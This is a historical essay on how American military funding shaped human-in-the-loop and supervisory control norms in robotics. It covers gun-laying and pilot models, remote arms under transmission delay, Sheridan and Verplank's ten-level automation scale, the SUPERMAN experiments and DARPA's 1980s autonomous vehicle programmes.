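# How defence funding shaped human-in-the-loop norms in robotics and autonomy

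## What "human in the loop" means and how a funder can shape a norm

"Human in the loop" is a phrase from control engineering that now covers almost any arrangement in which a person keeps some say over what a machine does. The loop is a control loop, in which sensors measure a system's state, a controller compares it with the desired state, actuators move the system toward that state, and the sensors measure again. A pilot holding a heading by hand is part of such a loop, whereas a thermostat runs one without a person.

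Since the 1940s, American military agencies have paid for much of the research on where a person belongs in the loop and what that person should be able to see, approve and stop. Nuclear laboratories, the space programme, civil aviation and the process industries worked on the same questions with other funding. So a later civilian practice's resemblance to a military operator's console isn't enough to establish where the practice came from.

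### One robot, several arrangements

A single bomb-disposal robot can illustrate every arrangement. *Advanced Explosive Ordnance Disposal Robotic System (AEODRS)* (Hinton, Zeher and colleagues, 2011) describes a family of these robots that the US Navy was sponsoring for bomb technicians across the armed services. The smallest fits in a backpack. It has cameras, a jointed arm with a gripper, a data link to a handheld controller, and a module for "autonomous behaviors", which lets it navigate and make some arm movements by itself. Its main job is to look around, but it can also help place a countercharge, an explosive that disrupts the bomb.

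Teleoperation is continuous control of a distant machine by a person. A technician sending a robot towards an abandoned bag, for example, would work the controls the whole way, watching the camera picture and correcting the robot as it moved. In supervisory control, the person sets goals, watches and intervenes, while a computer closes the moment-to-moment control loop. The technician would mark a spot beside the bag and let the robot drive there. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) gave much the same definition of supervisory control in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*. They thought its essential feature was the computer between operator and process, which they compared to a knowledgeable member of staff.

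Those two terms describe who steers, while the loop terms describe whether a person can block or stop a particular action. A human is in the loop when the machine cannot complete an action until a person acts or approves, as when the robot has placed its charge but cannot fire it until the technician presses a button. A human is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as the technician could during the drive to the bag. A human is out of the loop when nobody can intervene in time, as when the data link drops behind a wall and the robot carries on with its last instruction. All three could happen within ten minutes, so calling a whole machine "human in the loop" means little without naming the action.

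Human supervision depends on whether the operator has time to intervene. The best-known definitions for weapons come from *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic that called for a ban on weapons able to choose and attack targets alone. *Losing Humanity* sorts robotic weapons by whether they need a human command to select targets and use force, act under an operator who can override them ("on the loop"), or act with no human input. It also counts a weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is very limited. The report found that no fully autonomous weapon existed yet, and it classed the C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, as automatic. Even for this gun, it reported doubts about the value of supervision. The operator can veto the computer, but the report quoted the writer Peter Singer,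 who put the time for doing so at half a second and thought few operators would be willing to challenge the machine.

### Controller, authoriser, teacher

People who say "human in the loop" may have quite different people in mind. One is the controller, a working part of the machinery. Smith (1967), in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, wrote a volume for NASA under the title "Man in the Loop", and treated the pilot as an engineer would treat a motor or a filter. For a pilot who watches an error on a display and tries to cancel it, Smith gave this formula, here with simpler letters:

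Y = K · e^(−jωτ) · (1 + jωA) / [(1 + jωS)(1 + jωM)]

Y is the pilot's response to an error oscillating at frequency ω, and j is the square root of minus one, used to track timing. K is how hard the pilot reacts, usually between 1 and 100. The delay τ, the time nerves and brain need, is 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. A stands for anticipation (up to 2.5 seconds), S for smoothing (up to 20 seconds) and M for muscle lag (0.1 to 0.6 seconds). The pilot unconsciously tunes K, A and S to keep the loop stable. When the craft starts to behave differently, the pilot has to retune them, and Smith warned that this might take 15 to 30 seconds, which could be catastrophic in an emergency. Those figures come from people following a signal on a display, and judging whether to shoot is surely harder, but they suggest that the C-RAM operator's half second allows little more than a hand movement.

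An authoriser is in the loop because somebody has to answer for a consequential act. The act waits for that person's consent, or at least stays open to their veto. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* of 2009, a forecast for unmanned aircraft up to 2047, used "in the loop" in this sense. It predicted that people would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions. It also called for commanders to set the permitted autonomy for each mission, much as they set rules of engagement (orders on when, where, against whom and with whose approval force may be used). A slow or clumsy person can be a valid authoriser if they have the authority and enough information to use it.

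The controller and the authoriser are often the same person, and Smith, writing for a civil space agency, had already noticed how a norm that gives someone authority leads designers to give them control as well. Smith wrote that a human aboard is "by convention, given command authority over the system". Command requires the means to interrupt any automatic function. A pilot who may have to take over a function at short notice must follow it closely throughout, so the designer may as well give it to the pilot, even where an automatic system would have done the job efficiently.

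The most recent role for the human in the loop is that of teacher. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), an article on how society might govern algorithms, gives the example of someone who helps train a spam filter by marking an email as spam. The article also quotes Sheridan's definition of supervisory control, so it was plainly written with the older literature in mind, but the person now has a different kind of power. Clicking "spam" improves the filter's later guesses but does not itself hold up the next message. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, name three similar lineages.

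Some researchers would drop the phrase for most uses. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot has a loop because the instruction travels back to its motors. Software that advises on a loan or a hospital admission usually has no such return path, so "in the loop" comes closer to its office meaning of being kept informed. They accept that training can form a genuine loop, but nobody designed it for oversight. Their complaint about vagueness is fair, and the remedy is probably to ask each time whether the person steers, approves or teaches.

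### Who paid

Four American funders come up again and again:

- The Office of Naval Research pays universities and laboratories for work the Navy may need later. It sponsored Thomas Sheridan's research on supervisory control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as the Naval Ocean Systems Center recorded in a report on an undersea robot arm.
- The Air Force Office of Scientific Research pays for the Air Force's basic science, including studies of how people work with machines.
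- The Army Research Office pays for basic research at universities, sometimes with a use already in mind. One of its calls, for work on laser sensing, suggested field artillery targeting.
- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for ambitious, time-limited programmes built around an ability that nobody has yet, such as its 2010 call for a camera that could report by itself what the people in view were doing.

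The details about artillery and cameras come from *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024), which draws on a search of 7,187 documents from Defense Department funding calls between 2007 and 2023. The paper reports that the department accounted for 41.2% of federal spending on research and development in 2022. Less than a tenth of the department's share went to basic and applied research, and most of the rest went to building and testing systems. Robotics funding still grew quickly. Charles Shoemaker of the Army Research Laboratory told a workshop in November 2004 that yearly spending on robotics-related work had risen from about $40 million to $750 million in twenty years (National Research Council, *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots*, 2005).

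Other funders faced the same problems. Nuclear laboratories needed arms that could handle radioactive material while the operator stayed behind a wall. Draper's *Human Factors in Telemanipulation* drew on long experience with such arms at Oak Ridge, in work the Department of Energy funded under a programme on reprocessing nuclear fuel. NASA faced these problems with Smith's pilots, while civil aviation and the process industry came to the subject through accidents and control rooms. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), several veterans of the field told its history. Christopher Wickens discussed the old belief that automation helps in routine operation but leaves people worse prepared when it fails, and traced it to studies of accidents caused by automated flight decks and to research in industrial plants.

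### How money can turn into a convention

The most direct way for a funder to spread a convention is to refuse to buy anything that departs from it. Officials approved the requirement for the bomb-disposal robot in March 2014, according to NAVSEA, the Navy command that buys its ships and equipment. Suppliers had to build to that requirement. Hinton and colleagues explain that one aim of the programme was to make controllers look and behave alike across the whole family of robots, so that operators would need less training. The aim of reducing training therefore determines what technicians see, and which commands are available to them, on all three sizes of robot.

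Standards can carry such choices beyond the first customer. *Integration of Advanced Explosive Ordnance Disposal Robotic Systems* (Hinton, Burck et al., 2013) reports that the government kept ownership of the robot's architecture and of the specifications for connecting its modules, while several companies built the modules. The programme used the Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems for messages between controller and robot. This had by then become a Society of Automotive Engineers standard, so a civilian manufacturer could adopt it without dealing with the Navy. Its influence on human oversight is limited, though, because a message format specifies how a stop command reaches the motors but not whether anyone has to be watching.

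Calls for proposals influence researchers more gently. Applicants have to present their work as a solution to the funder's problem, and Widder and colleagues found this even in calls for "basic research". They also found that the officials who write the calls tend to praise a technique, concede one small problem with it (typically that it fails in realistic conditions) and offer money to fix it. The human's role can change with the funder's problem. In 2010 DARPA wanted a camera that would watch and raise alerts by itself, but in 2022 it asked for software that would learn new concepts by working alongside a human analyst.

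Academics also influenced the funders. Techniques appeared in funding calls shortly after academics adopted them. In the late 2010s, several calls forbade deep learning, the method behind today's AI, but researchers elsewhere kept developing it. Widder and colleagues openly criticise military funding, and they read the calls but not the contracts that followed, so their evidence concerns what officials hoped to get.

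A funder can also shape a norm through what it measures. Shoemaker's account of the Army's experimental vehicles covered 600 kilometres of test runs. The vehicles drove 93% of the distance by themselves at one site and 96% in an urban area, and when people had to step in, it took them one to three minutes. By this measure, every human intervention counts against the robot. Yet the report of the same workshop, which the Army Research Laboratory supported, opens by calling it "essential to retain human operators in the control loop". It argues that early roboticists were struggling against nature and could aim for full autonomy, whereas a soldier's robot faces an intelligent enemy whose moves are hard to predict. The Army was therefore paying for work that endorsed keeping the operator, but also for a measure that rewarded removing the need for one. Which shaped engineers' habits more is an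 open question, but Widder and colleagues cite earlier work by Gururaja on language technology, where the Defense Department's turn to benchmarks changed the direction and culture of the whole field.

Last, funders pay for people, who take their habits with them when they move. In the history by Hancock and colleagues, Raja Parasuraman recalls that by the late 1980s several researchers had proposed automation that takes over more or less of a task as the operator's workload changes. They lacked experiments, which a Navy programme on cockpits paid for. Michael Barnes, a central figure in that programme, later worked on unmanned vehicles and introduced the aims of the Army's 2004 workshop.

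Careers don't always begin with defence money, however. Brooks and Sheridan's *Superman* describes a computer-assisted robot arm that Thurston Brooks worked on as a master's student at MIT, in a project that belonged to Sea Grant, a civilian marine programme. Their *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, on the same arm, lists the address of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory next to MIT's. The Office of Naval Research was also funding the MIT laboratory, which had recently published Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), the source of the ten-level scale of automation that later writers kept citing.

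### What counts as evidence

A contract number, an acknowledgement, a citation or a shared author links a funder to an idea. Resemblance alone is not enough, because two groups of engineers who face the same delay or danger may well design the same button independently. The links also differ in what they can prove. For example, Human Rights Watch quoted the Air Force planners' sentence about moving from "in" to "on" the loop, which shows that it knew the military vocabulary. But it described its own threefold division as already often used, so the origin of that division remains unclear.

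The 1984 report by Sheridan and Hennessy is a harder case. The National Research Council set up the committee behind it in October 1980 at the request of the Office of Naval Research, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and an Army institute for behavioural science. The opening pages carry a Navy contract number, which is very direct evidence of payment. But NASA and the National Science Foundation had joined the sponsors by the time the report came out. The nine experts who met in Florida in February 1983 included people from a NASA research centre, Denmark's Risø National Laboratory and Westinghouse, a builder of nuclear reactors. Their examples of supervisory control included nuclear power plants, modern aircraft and military command systems.

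The armed services can therefore take much of the credit for the meeting, but a contract number cannot establish whether they were also responsible for the definition that came out of it. To show that they were, one would want a requirement or a call in which a military sponsor asked for the convention before researchers had adopted it, and some sign that the nuclear, space and aviation engineers at the meeting had not already been working that way.

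## Operators, remote arms and the first scale of automation, 1940s to 1978

The first engineers to measure a person as part of a control loop were studying guns. A gun-layer, the soldier who aims, watches the gap between the sight and a moving target and turns a handle to close it. In England during the Second World War, the electrical engineer Arnold Tustin ran tests on a power-driven gun to find out how the layer's hand movements depended on that gap. He hoped the relationship would be roughly linear, with twice the gap bringing twice the correction, because engineers already had a good theory of linear automatic controllers and could then apply it to the gun and the layer together.

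No person is perfectly linear, so Tustin divided the gun layer's behaviour into a "describing function", the best-fitting linear rule, and a "remnant", the hand movement left unexplained by that rule. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, call Tustin the pioneer of the field. They add that researchers at MIT's Radiation Laboratory and the Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground made the same assumption about gun-aiming without knowing of his work.

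Engineers had wanted such a theory for some time. In 1930 two British researchers, Crowley and Skan, had judged the mathematics of a piloted aircraft almost impossible, because a pilot who changes aircraft also changes habits. McRuer and Krendel think the bigger obstacle was the lack of a theory of feedback. That theory matured in the early 1940s, just as the armed forces were acquiring complex weapons that could not work without a human operator. Bekey's NASA-funded tutorial, *The Human Operator in Control Systems* (1969), also dates research on tracking to wartime tank turrets and anti-aircraft guns, so in this case at least, the military need preceded the research.

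The US Army Air Forces, by contrast, changed the equipment to suit the operator. In May 1945 they set up a Psychology Branch at Wright Field in Ohio under Lieutenant Colonel Paul Fitts, who complained that engineers wanted to design for the operator but mostly lacked the data. Its researchers and their successors recorded where pilots' eyes rested, measured how accurately people read dials, and worked out how a needle should move when someone turns a knob. Green, Self and Ellifritt (1995), in *50 Years of Human Engineering*, count more than 2,500 publications from the laboratory by the end of 1994. The laboratory produced the book for its own anniversary, so the claim that the branch was the American military's first organised commitment to human engineering deserves a little caution.

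After the war, the Navy and the Air Force used small contracts to apply the gun-laying mathematics to pilots. The Navy funded Goodyear Aircraft, and the Air Force funded the Franklin Institute, Princeton University and a small firm called Control Specialists. A later Air Force contract, AF 33(616)-7501, funded *Human Pilot Dynamics in Compensatory Systems* (McRuer, Graham and colleagues, 1965), which set out to check and extend the existing model of the pilot. NASA also became a major sponsor, and from the 1960s it ran the field's annual conference with the Air Force.

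### The crossover model

In the standard experiment, an operator watches a display that shows only an error, such as a dot's distance from a line, and moves a stick to bring the dot back. A random-looking disturbance keeps pushing the dot away. A simulated machine connects the stick to the dot, and the experimenter can change how the machine responds.

Crowley and Skan were right that people adapt, since the operators changed their behaviour with every machine. But they changed it in such a way that operator and machine together behaved much the same each time. Near one particular frequency, the pair followed a simple rule, which engineers call the crossover model:

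Y_p · Y_c ≈ ω_c · e^(−jωT) / (jω)

- ω is how fast the error oscillates, in radians per second. A full cycle is 2π radians, or about 6.3.
- j keeps track of timing, as in Smith's formula for the pilot.
- Y_p is the operator's response to the error on the display.
- Y_c is the machine's response to the operator's hand.
- ω_c is the crossover frequency, at which the combined response is exactly as large as the error. The pair can suppress errors slower than this, but they can't keep up with much faster ones.
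- T is the total delay, mostly the time that nerves, brain and muscles need. The term e^(−jωT) makes the response late without changing its size.
- Dividing by jω makes the response weaker as the error gets faster, and delays it by a quarter of a cycle.

Dividing both sides by Y_c gives the operator's response. If the stick sets the dot's speed, Y_c is K/(jω), where K is the machine's sensitivity, and the operator's response is (ω_c/K) · e^(−jωT). The operator pushes in proportion to the error, slightly late. If the stick sets the dot's acceleration instead, Y_c is K/(jω)², and the operator's response gains an extra factor of jω. The operator must now react to how quickly the error is growing, and so anticipate it. People can learn to do this, but McRuer and Krendel warn that such adjustments cause stress, demand concentration and leave operators less able to deal with anything unexpected.

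The model also predicts when the loop will become unstable. A correction that arrives half a cycle (180 degrees) late pushes the dot in the direction it is already going, which keeps the oscillation going. The phase margin is how far the lag at the crossover frequency falls short of 180 degrees. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second, or roughly one cycle every two seconds, the division by jω adds 90 degrees of lag and the delay adds 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 radians, or about 52 degrees. That leaves a margin of about 38 degrees, so the loop is stable.

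Now suppose the machine is far away and the link adds one second of delay, so T is 1.3 seconds. The margin falls to zero when ω_c × 1.3 equals π/2, at about 1.2 radians per second. An operator who keeps correcting at the old rate of 3 radians per second is well past that limit, and each correction makes the swing worse. To recover the 38-degree margin, the operator has to slow to about 0.7 radians per second, or one cycle every nine seconds. Bekey describes a similar problem in aircraft, where a pilot whose corrections always come too late can set off a growing oscillation. In some cases the pilot can stop it by letting go of the controls.

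MathWorks, an engineering software company, still offers the crossover model as a ready-made component for simulations and cites the report McRuer and Krendel wrote at the request of a NATO panel. The citation is good evidence that military-sponsored research reached ordinary engineering practice. The company warns that the model holds only near the crossover frequency and not for sudden jumps in the input. The model also assumes a practised operator who gives the task full attention. It describes only steering and has no term for permission.

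### From nuclear arms to supervisory control

Nuclear laboratories had been handling radioactive material with remote arms since the 1940s. Raymond Goertz, an engineer at Argonne National Laboratory, built the arms in pairs. The operator moved a "master" arm on the safe side of a wall, and a "slave" arm copied the movement on the other side. Mechanical linkages joined the first pairs, and electric motors drove later ones. In a motor-driven pair with force feedback, when an obstacle holds the slave back from the master's position, a motor pushes against the operator's hand in proportion to the distance between the two positions. This lets the operator feel the slave touch a bench.

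Argonne belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that also made the country's nuclear weapons, so this money is hard to call purely civilian or purely military. The arms were teleoperated, with negligible delay because the operator was only a few metres away.

A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, so by the crossover model, continuous steering over that link would have to be extremely slow. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) reported an experiment on how delay affected the time people needed to do a simple task with a remote arm. Ferrell (1965) studied more complex tasks in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*. Without being told to, most of the operators made a move, stopped, waited to see the result, and then moved again.

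The strategy works because the operator no longer tracks the error continuously. Each move is open-loop, meaning that the operator makes it without feedback, so there is nothing to set off an oscillation. The price is time. In a simplified form, the rule is:

time with delay ≈ time without delay + (number of waits × delay)

For example, a job that takes 30 seconds on the bench and needs twelve waits would take about 66 seconds with a three-second delay. (This leaves out the operator's reaction time, which adds to each wait.) Ferrell could accurately predict completion times under delay from data taken without it. Later experiments at MIT, with an arm that could move and turn in every direction, confirmed that the extra time grew in proportion to the number of waits. They also showed that delay did the most harm in the parts of a task that required the most precision, because those parts need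 the most looking. Brooks and Sheridan, summing up several such studies, reported that delay could make a task take at least four times as long.

When every look at the remote site adds a delay, an operator can save time by looking less often, but this is safe only if equipment at the site monitors the work instead. The need for this is especially clear when an arm starts to drop a rock, because it has to tighten its grip before news of the slip could reach Earth. In 1967 Ferrell and Sheridan proposed a solution for deep space, which they called supervisory control and modelled on the relationship between a human supervisor and a subordinate. The operator would plan the work, teach the remote computer how to do it, monitor the results, correct mistakes and otherwise trust the computer to do the job.

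Sheridan and Ferrell (1969) took the idea beyond control engineering with *Human Control of Remote Computer-Manipulators*, presented at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. By the early 1970s, engineers under a NASA contract had built a computer simulation of a local and a remote station with an adjustable delay between them. Operators could choose among three increasingly automatic levels of control, the first purely manual. The most automatic level, which included a simple programming language for novices, helped both with no delay and with a three-second delay.

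### The Navy's undersea problem and the ten levels

In 1966 the United States lost a hydrogen bomb in the sea off Palomares, Spain. It landed on a slope at the edge of an undersea canyon, still attached to a drifting parachute. The crewed submersible *Alvin* became entangled while marking the spot and then kept its distance, so an uncrewed vehicle, CURV I, attached the lines that raised the bomb. Brooks and Sheridan, who open their account of undersea manipulation with this story, write that within a decade remote vehicles had gone from a handful of simple ones to more than fifty sophisticated ones.

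The case for taking people out of the water was strong. Commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate, and one survey described 39 emergencies on crewed submersibles that had endangered or killed people. For a welding job deeper than about 40 metres, a remote vehicle cost less per hour on the bottom than any alternative. But divers worked about four times faster, on average, than remote arms.

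A vehicle without a cable would have the most freedom to move, but it would have to communicate by sound. Brooks and Sheridan put the speed of sound in water at about 1,600 metres per second, so a vehicle 1,600 metres down has a delay of one second each way. Under the crossover model, this two-second round trip plus the operator's own 0.3-second delay limits stable steering to below 0.7 radians per second. Bandwidth was also limited. Brooks and Sheridan estimated that sound could carry about 30,000 bits per second, against 300,000 for a coaxial cable and three million for an optical fibre. Even a coarse television picture would take about two seconds to arrive, whereas a command such as "take off this nut" needs very few bits.

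This was the background to Sheridan and Verplank's report for the Office of Naval Research, a 188-page review covering work from March 1977 to June 1978. It dealt with undersea tasks, the hardware and software for doing them, and what researchers knew about how well people control remote arms. The MIT group's argument for supervisory control, which it also put to a conference on manual control, went roughly as follows:

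1. Some undersea jobs are always the same, and fixed automation can do them. Many others are different each time.
2. Divers are reaching the limits of safe depth, while remote arms are still clumsy and have poor senses.
3. A fully autonomous robot would be attractive, but nobody has one or understands how to build one.
4. Failures under the sea are expensive, so designers should be conservative.
5. The quickest and most reliable improvement is therefore to add a modest amount of computing to a remote arm and leave the higher-level planning and decisions to a person.

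The group expected computers to take over some human functions in time. It thought this would put greater demands on the functions left to people, so the need for good communication between person and computer would grow.

It also distinguished sharing control from trading it. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at once, as when the computer steadies an arm that the person is steering. They trade control when one hands the task over to the other. In either case, the person is still responsible for planning, giving orders, adjusting the machine while monitoring it, and stepping in to take over.

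Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation sets out the division for a single decision. Its ten levels, in paraphrase, are:

1. The person works out what to do and gives the computer a finished instruction to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and recommends one, which the person is free to ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it.
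5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person about it in plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person afterwards.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person afterwards only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the person afterwards only if it judges that the person should know.
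10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, does it if so, and tells the person only if it judges that the person should know.

The human is in the loop at levels 1 to 5, on the loop at level 6 and out of the loop from level 7 upwards. The change from consent to veto therefore falls between levels 5 and 6. It is a bigger change than one step on a ten-level scale suggests, because if the person falls asleep, the work stops at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

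Level 6 also depends heavily on the words "in plenty of time". The C-RAM operator with half a second to veto a shot is formally at level 6 but probably close to level 7 in practice. The top four levels differ mainly in what the person finds out afterwards, which matters to anyone who has to answer for the result or fix it.

Sheridan and Verplank described these levels without recommending a single level for all tasks. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised the scale so that designers could rate information-gathering, analysis, decision and action separately. Other researchers later questioned whether levels were useful at all.

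### What SUPERMAN tested

Brooks built a system called SUPERMAN to test whether supervisory control was better than steering by hand. It had a minicomputer, a panel of buttons and an Argonne E2, a master–slave arm of Goertz's type that the MIT laboratory had modified. The operator programmed the arm by demonstrating positions and pressing buttons for commands such as "grasp" or "open".

The program for removing a nut shows how this worked. The operator put the slave's hand on the nut and handed over control. The computer gripped the nut, turned it half a turn and pulled. If the arm sensed more than a set force, the nut was still on its bolt, so the computer released it, turned the hand back and repeated the cycle. If the force was lower, the nut was free. The computer calculated every movement from the hand's starting position, so the same program worked on a nut anywhere within reach. It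 needed no vision because the operator had already found the nut.

The operator could interrupt at any moment by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button. A red panic button cut the power. If the arm hit something, the computer backed it away, sounded an alarm and waited for instructions.

Taking over from SUPERMAN's computer was harder than disengaging an aircraft's autopilot, even in a laboratory with no transmission delay. The computer moved the slave arm while the master stayed where it was, so the two arms were usually in different positions when the operator intervened. An instant handover would have made the slave lunge. Brooks and Sheridan therefore preserved the mismatch at the moment of takeover and shrank it gradually. Shrinking it too fast disturbed the operator's movements, while shrinking it too slowly left the operator to deal with an emergency using a misaligned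 arm. They settled on a fixed rate that the operator could speed up.

The experiments compared supervisory control with four kinds of manual control. In two of them, operators used switches or a joystick to set the speed of the arm's movements. The other two used the master arm, with and without force feedback. Operators watched through either one camera or two. Testing every combination five times would have taken 1,120 runs, which Brooks and Sheridan cut to 680. Brooks took part himself and had more than 200 hours of practice. Four other participants had about 20 hours each, and two had three hours each.

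| Task | People tested | Speed under supervisory control |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching a tool from a rack | 3 | Faster than all manual modes except the master arm with force feedback |
| Returning the tool | 3 | Same result |
| Removing a nut | 3 | Same result |
| Sorting 13 blocks into two buckets | 3 | Slower than the master arm, with or without force feedback |
| Opening or closing a valve | 1 | Faster than every manual mode with one camera; faster than only the more awkward modes with two |
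| Digging with a shovel | 1 | Slower than the master arm, with or without force feedback |

The main conclusion, that supervisory control beat everything except the master arm with force feedback, is a little too generous, since the master arm without force feedback also won at sorting and digging. Supervisory control had a more consistent advantage in errors, generally with fewer collisions and dropped objects, although the master arm did no worse in digging. It also introduced an error of its own when people sorting blocks sometimes pressed the wrong button and the computer, as instructed, sent the block to the wrong bucket.

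These results are best treated as a promising demonstration and not much more. Brooks and Sheridan did not run significance tests, and they calculated the supervisory times for the nut and the valve by adding the computer's fixed running time to the time a person took to find the object. Only one person was tested on the valve and the shovel, and that must have been Brooks, who performed all six tasks. The people who had barely practised gained the most from the computer's help, which is encouraging, but there were only two of them.

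The test's biggest omission was delay. The laboratory did not get its simulated delays and slow pictures working in time, so it never tested supervisory control in the conditions that had inspired it. Brooks and Sheridan argued that the test therefore understated the advantage of supervisory control, because delay would hurt manual control more. This is plausible given Ferrell's findings. People also complained of tiredness and boredom during the manual runs and needed rests, but did the supervisory runs back to back without complaint. Brooks and Sheridan had not planned to measure this.

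### Who paid for what

One Navy contract, N00014-77-C-0256, links much of this work. Its number appears in the official record of Sheridan and Verplank's report, and Brooks and Sheridan acknowledge it in their paper on the experiments. The prefix N00014 identifies the Office of Naval Research, and 77 is the fiscal year.

SUPERMAN was built around a nuclear laboratory's arm. According to Brooks's acknowledgements, civilian marine money from MIT's Sea Grant programme paid for developing the hardware and software, and the Office of Naval Research paid for the experiments and some of the theory. Gerald Malecki of that office monitored the research and gave advice.

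Malecki also took part in a Navy project to build a supervisory-controlled arm for a free-swimming submersible, so he dealt with both the university research and the Navy engineers who meant to use it. The Navy's own laboratory funded the arm, and the US Geological Survey, which then supervised offshore oil and gas operations, cooperated in the wider effort. Sheridan was still reporting to the same Navy programme in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984), under a new contract, N00014-83-K-0193.

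The Navy can take only limited credit for supervisory control, because Ferrell and Sheridan had proposed it in 1967, with spacecraft in mind, and the Navy-funded work behind the 1978 report did not begin until March 1977. During the 1960s, NASA's nuclear rocket project had put a major effort into remote manipulation. After the project was cancelled, there was little support for such work in space, and the Navy's undersea programme provided another place to pursue the idea. The Navy has a stronger claim to the ten-level scale, which came out of a report it paid for. But the Navy had asked for a review of undersea arms and may not have asked for a scale of automation, and the NASA-funded simulation had already offered its operators three levels of control.

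### Why the person stayed

Most of the reasons these engineers gave for keeping a person in the loop were technical. Delay made remote steering slow or unstable, low-bandwidth links could not carry a good picture, and computers could not recognise a valve in an arbitrary position. Sheridan wrote, "We automate what we understand and can predict", and the hope was that the human supervisor would deal with the rest. Such reasons can stop applying as technology improves. If a computer learns to find the valve, for example, they no longer justify having a person find it.

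Delay was the main argument for moving the fast inner loop from the operator to the remote computer, so it counts more against keeping a person than for it. The human kept the slower work of planning and correcting because nobody could automate it, and that work happened to tolerate delay.

Moral concern entered the undersea work mainly as concern for the operator's safety. Divers' deaths were a reason to bring people to the surface, but safety alone did not determine which of the ten levels of control a person would have there. The scale comes closest to a rule of accountability at level 7, where the computer must always report what it did, but Sheridan and Verplank dropped this requirement from the three levels above.

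Bekey came a little closer to the question of authority. In the tutorial, Bekey compared people and machines at length, writing that people can generalise from a few examples and resist ordinary jamming, while machines are faster and stronger and have better short-term memory. Bekey conceded that, except in simple cases, nobody could yet measure how useful a person was compared with an automatic controller. Bekey also noted that the choice between them often involves non-technical factors, such as government policy, but didn't discuss what such a policy might require. Smith had remarked in 1967 that a human aboard a spacecraft has command authority by convention, also without arguing for the convention.

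The recovery at Palomares might have prompted that argument, since a remotely controlled machine was handling a hydrogen bomb. Brooks and Sheridan drew the practical lesson that remote vehicles had proved capable and now needed better navigation, cameras and arms.

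## DARPA programmes for autonomous vehicles, cockpit aids and office assistants, 1983 to 2008

In October 1983 DARPA proposed to build computers that could see, understand speech and plan. The MIT group had kept a person in supervisory control largely because computers could do none of these things well. The programme's plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, puts the total for 1983 to 1993 at over $1 billion.

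The plan's military argument includes a story about a radar that tracked aircraft automatically. In a recent conflict, enemy aircraft had approached in groups of four and then split in four directions. The radar kept pointing at the middle of the group until it had lost all of them. People in the field worked out what was wrong but couldn't change the program, and new software took several days to arrive from home. DARPA concluded that computers with inflexible logic left commanders relying on people whenever the enemy did something new. In 1983 it treated this as a fault in computers that research could fix, although twenty years later the Army's robotics workshop cited the unpredictable enemy as a reason to keep the operator.

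### A vehicle, a cockpit and a fleet headquarters

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund the technology and let its uses emerge. According to a history by the Good Science Project, the agency's director, Robert Cooper, thought Washington would never accept that, and built the pitch around three military applications.

The Autonomous Land Vehicle was meant to scout for the Army. DARPA wanted it to travel more than 30 miles at up to about 40 miles an hour, choosing its own route, avoiding obstacles and reporting what it found. It would have no driver, and soldiers would read its reports from a safer place. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won a $10.6 million contract, and the University of Maryland supplied the first vision software.

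In May 1985 the vehicle followed about 1,000 metres of road in about 1,000 seconds, a slow walking pace. It steered by current camera images for 85% of the way. For the rest, when an image looked unreliable, it followed a path the software had calculated from earlier images. In November it completed a course with a sharp bend and a T-junction without this fallback, with the help of a laser scanner and a digital map. It later reached 20 km/h on a 10 km track with some obstacles, and in the summer of 1987 it drove across open country, around gullies and bushes, on a route it had planned itself.

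The demonstrations made the Autonomous Land Vehicle look more capable than it was. Changes in light and shadow altered its behaviour from day to day, and one obstacle-avoidance program that worked on the demonstration road failed in a car park. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University complained that Martin Marietta was "shopping" for existing techniques to get through the next demonstration. The Army had never asked for a robot scout, and one officer objected that this one was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, after a first phase that had cost more than $13 million.

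Much of the work continued at Carnegie Mellon, where DARPA had been funding a cheaper set of test vehicles, called NavLab, since about 1986. Graduate students could ride in them or travel alongside and fix the software on the spot. In 1995 a NavLab vehicle crossed the United States to San Diego, steering itself 98% of the way while the two researchers on board worked the throttle and brakes.

The Pilot's Associate was for the Air Force. It combined five expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The systems covered mission planning, the state of the aircraft, the situation outside, tactics and communication with the pilot. Lockheed received $13.2 million for an air-to-air version and McDonnell Aircraft $8.8 million for an air-to-ground one. Both companies agreed to pay half the development costs because they hoped the work would help them win the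 contract for the next fighter.

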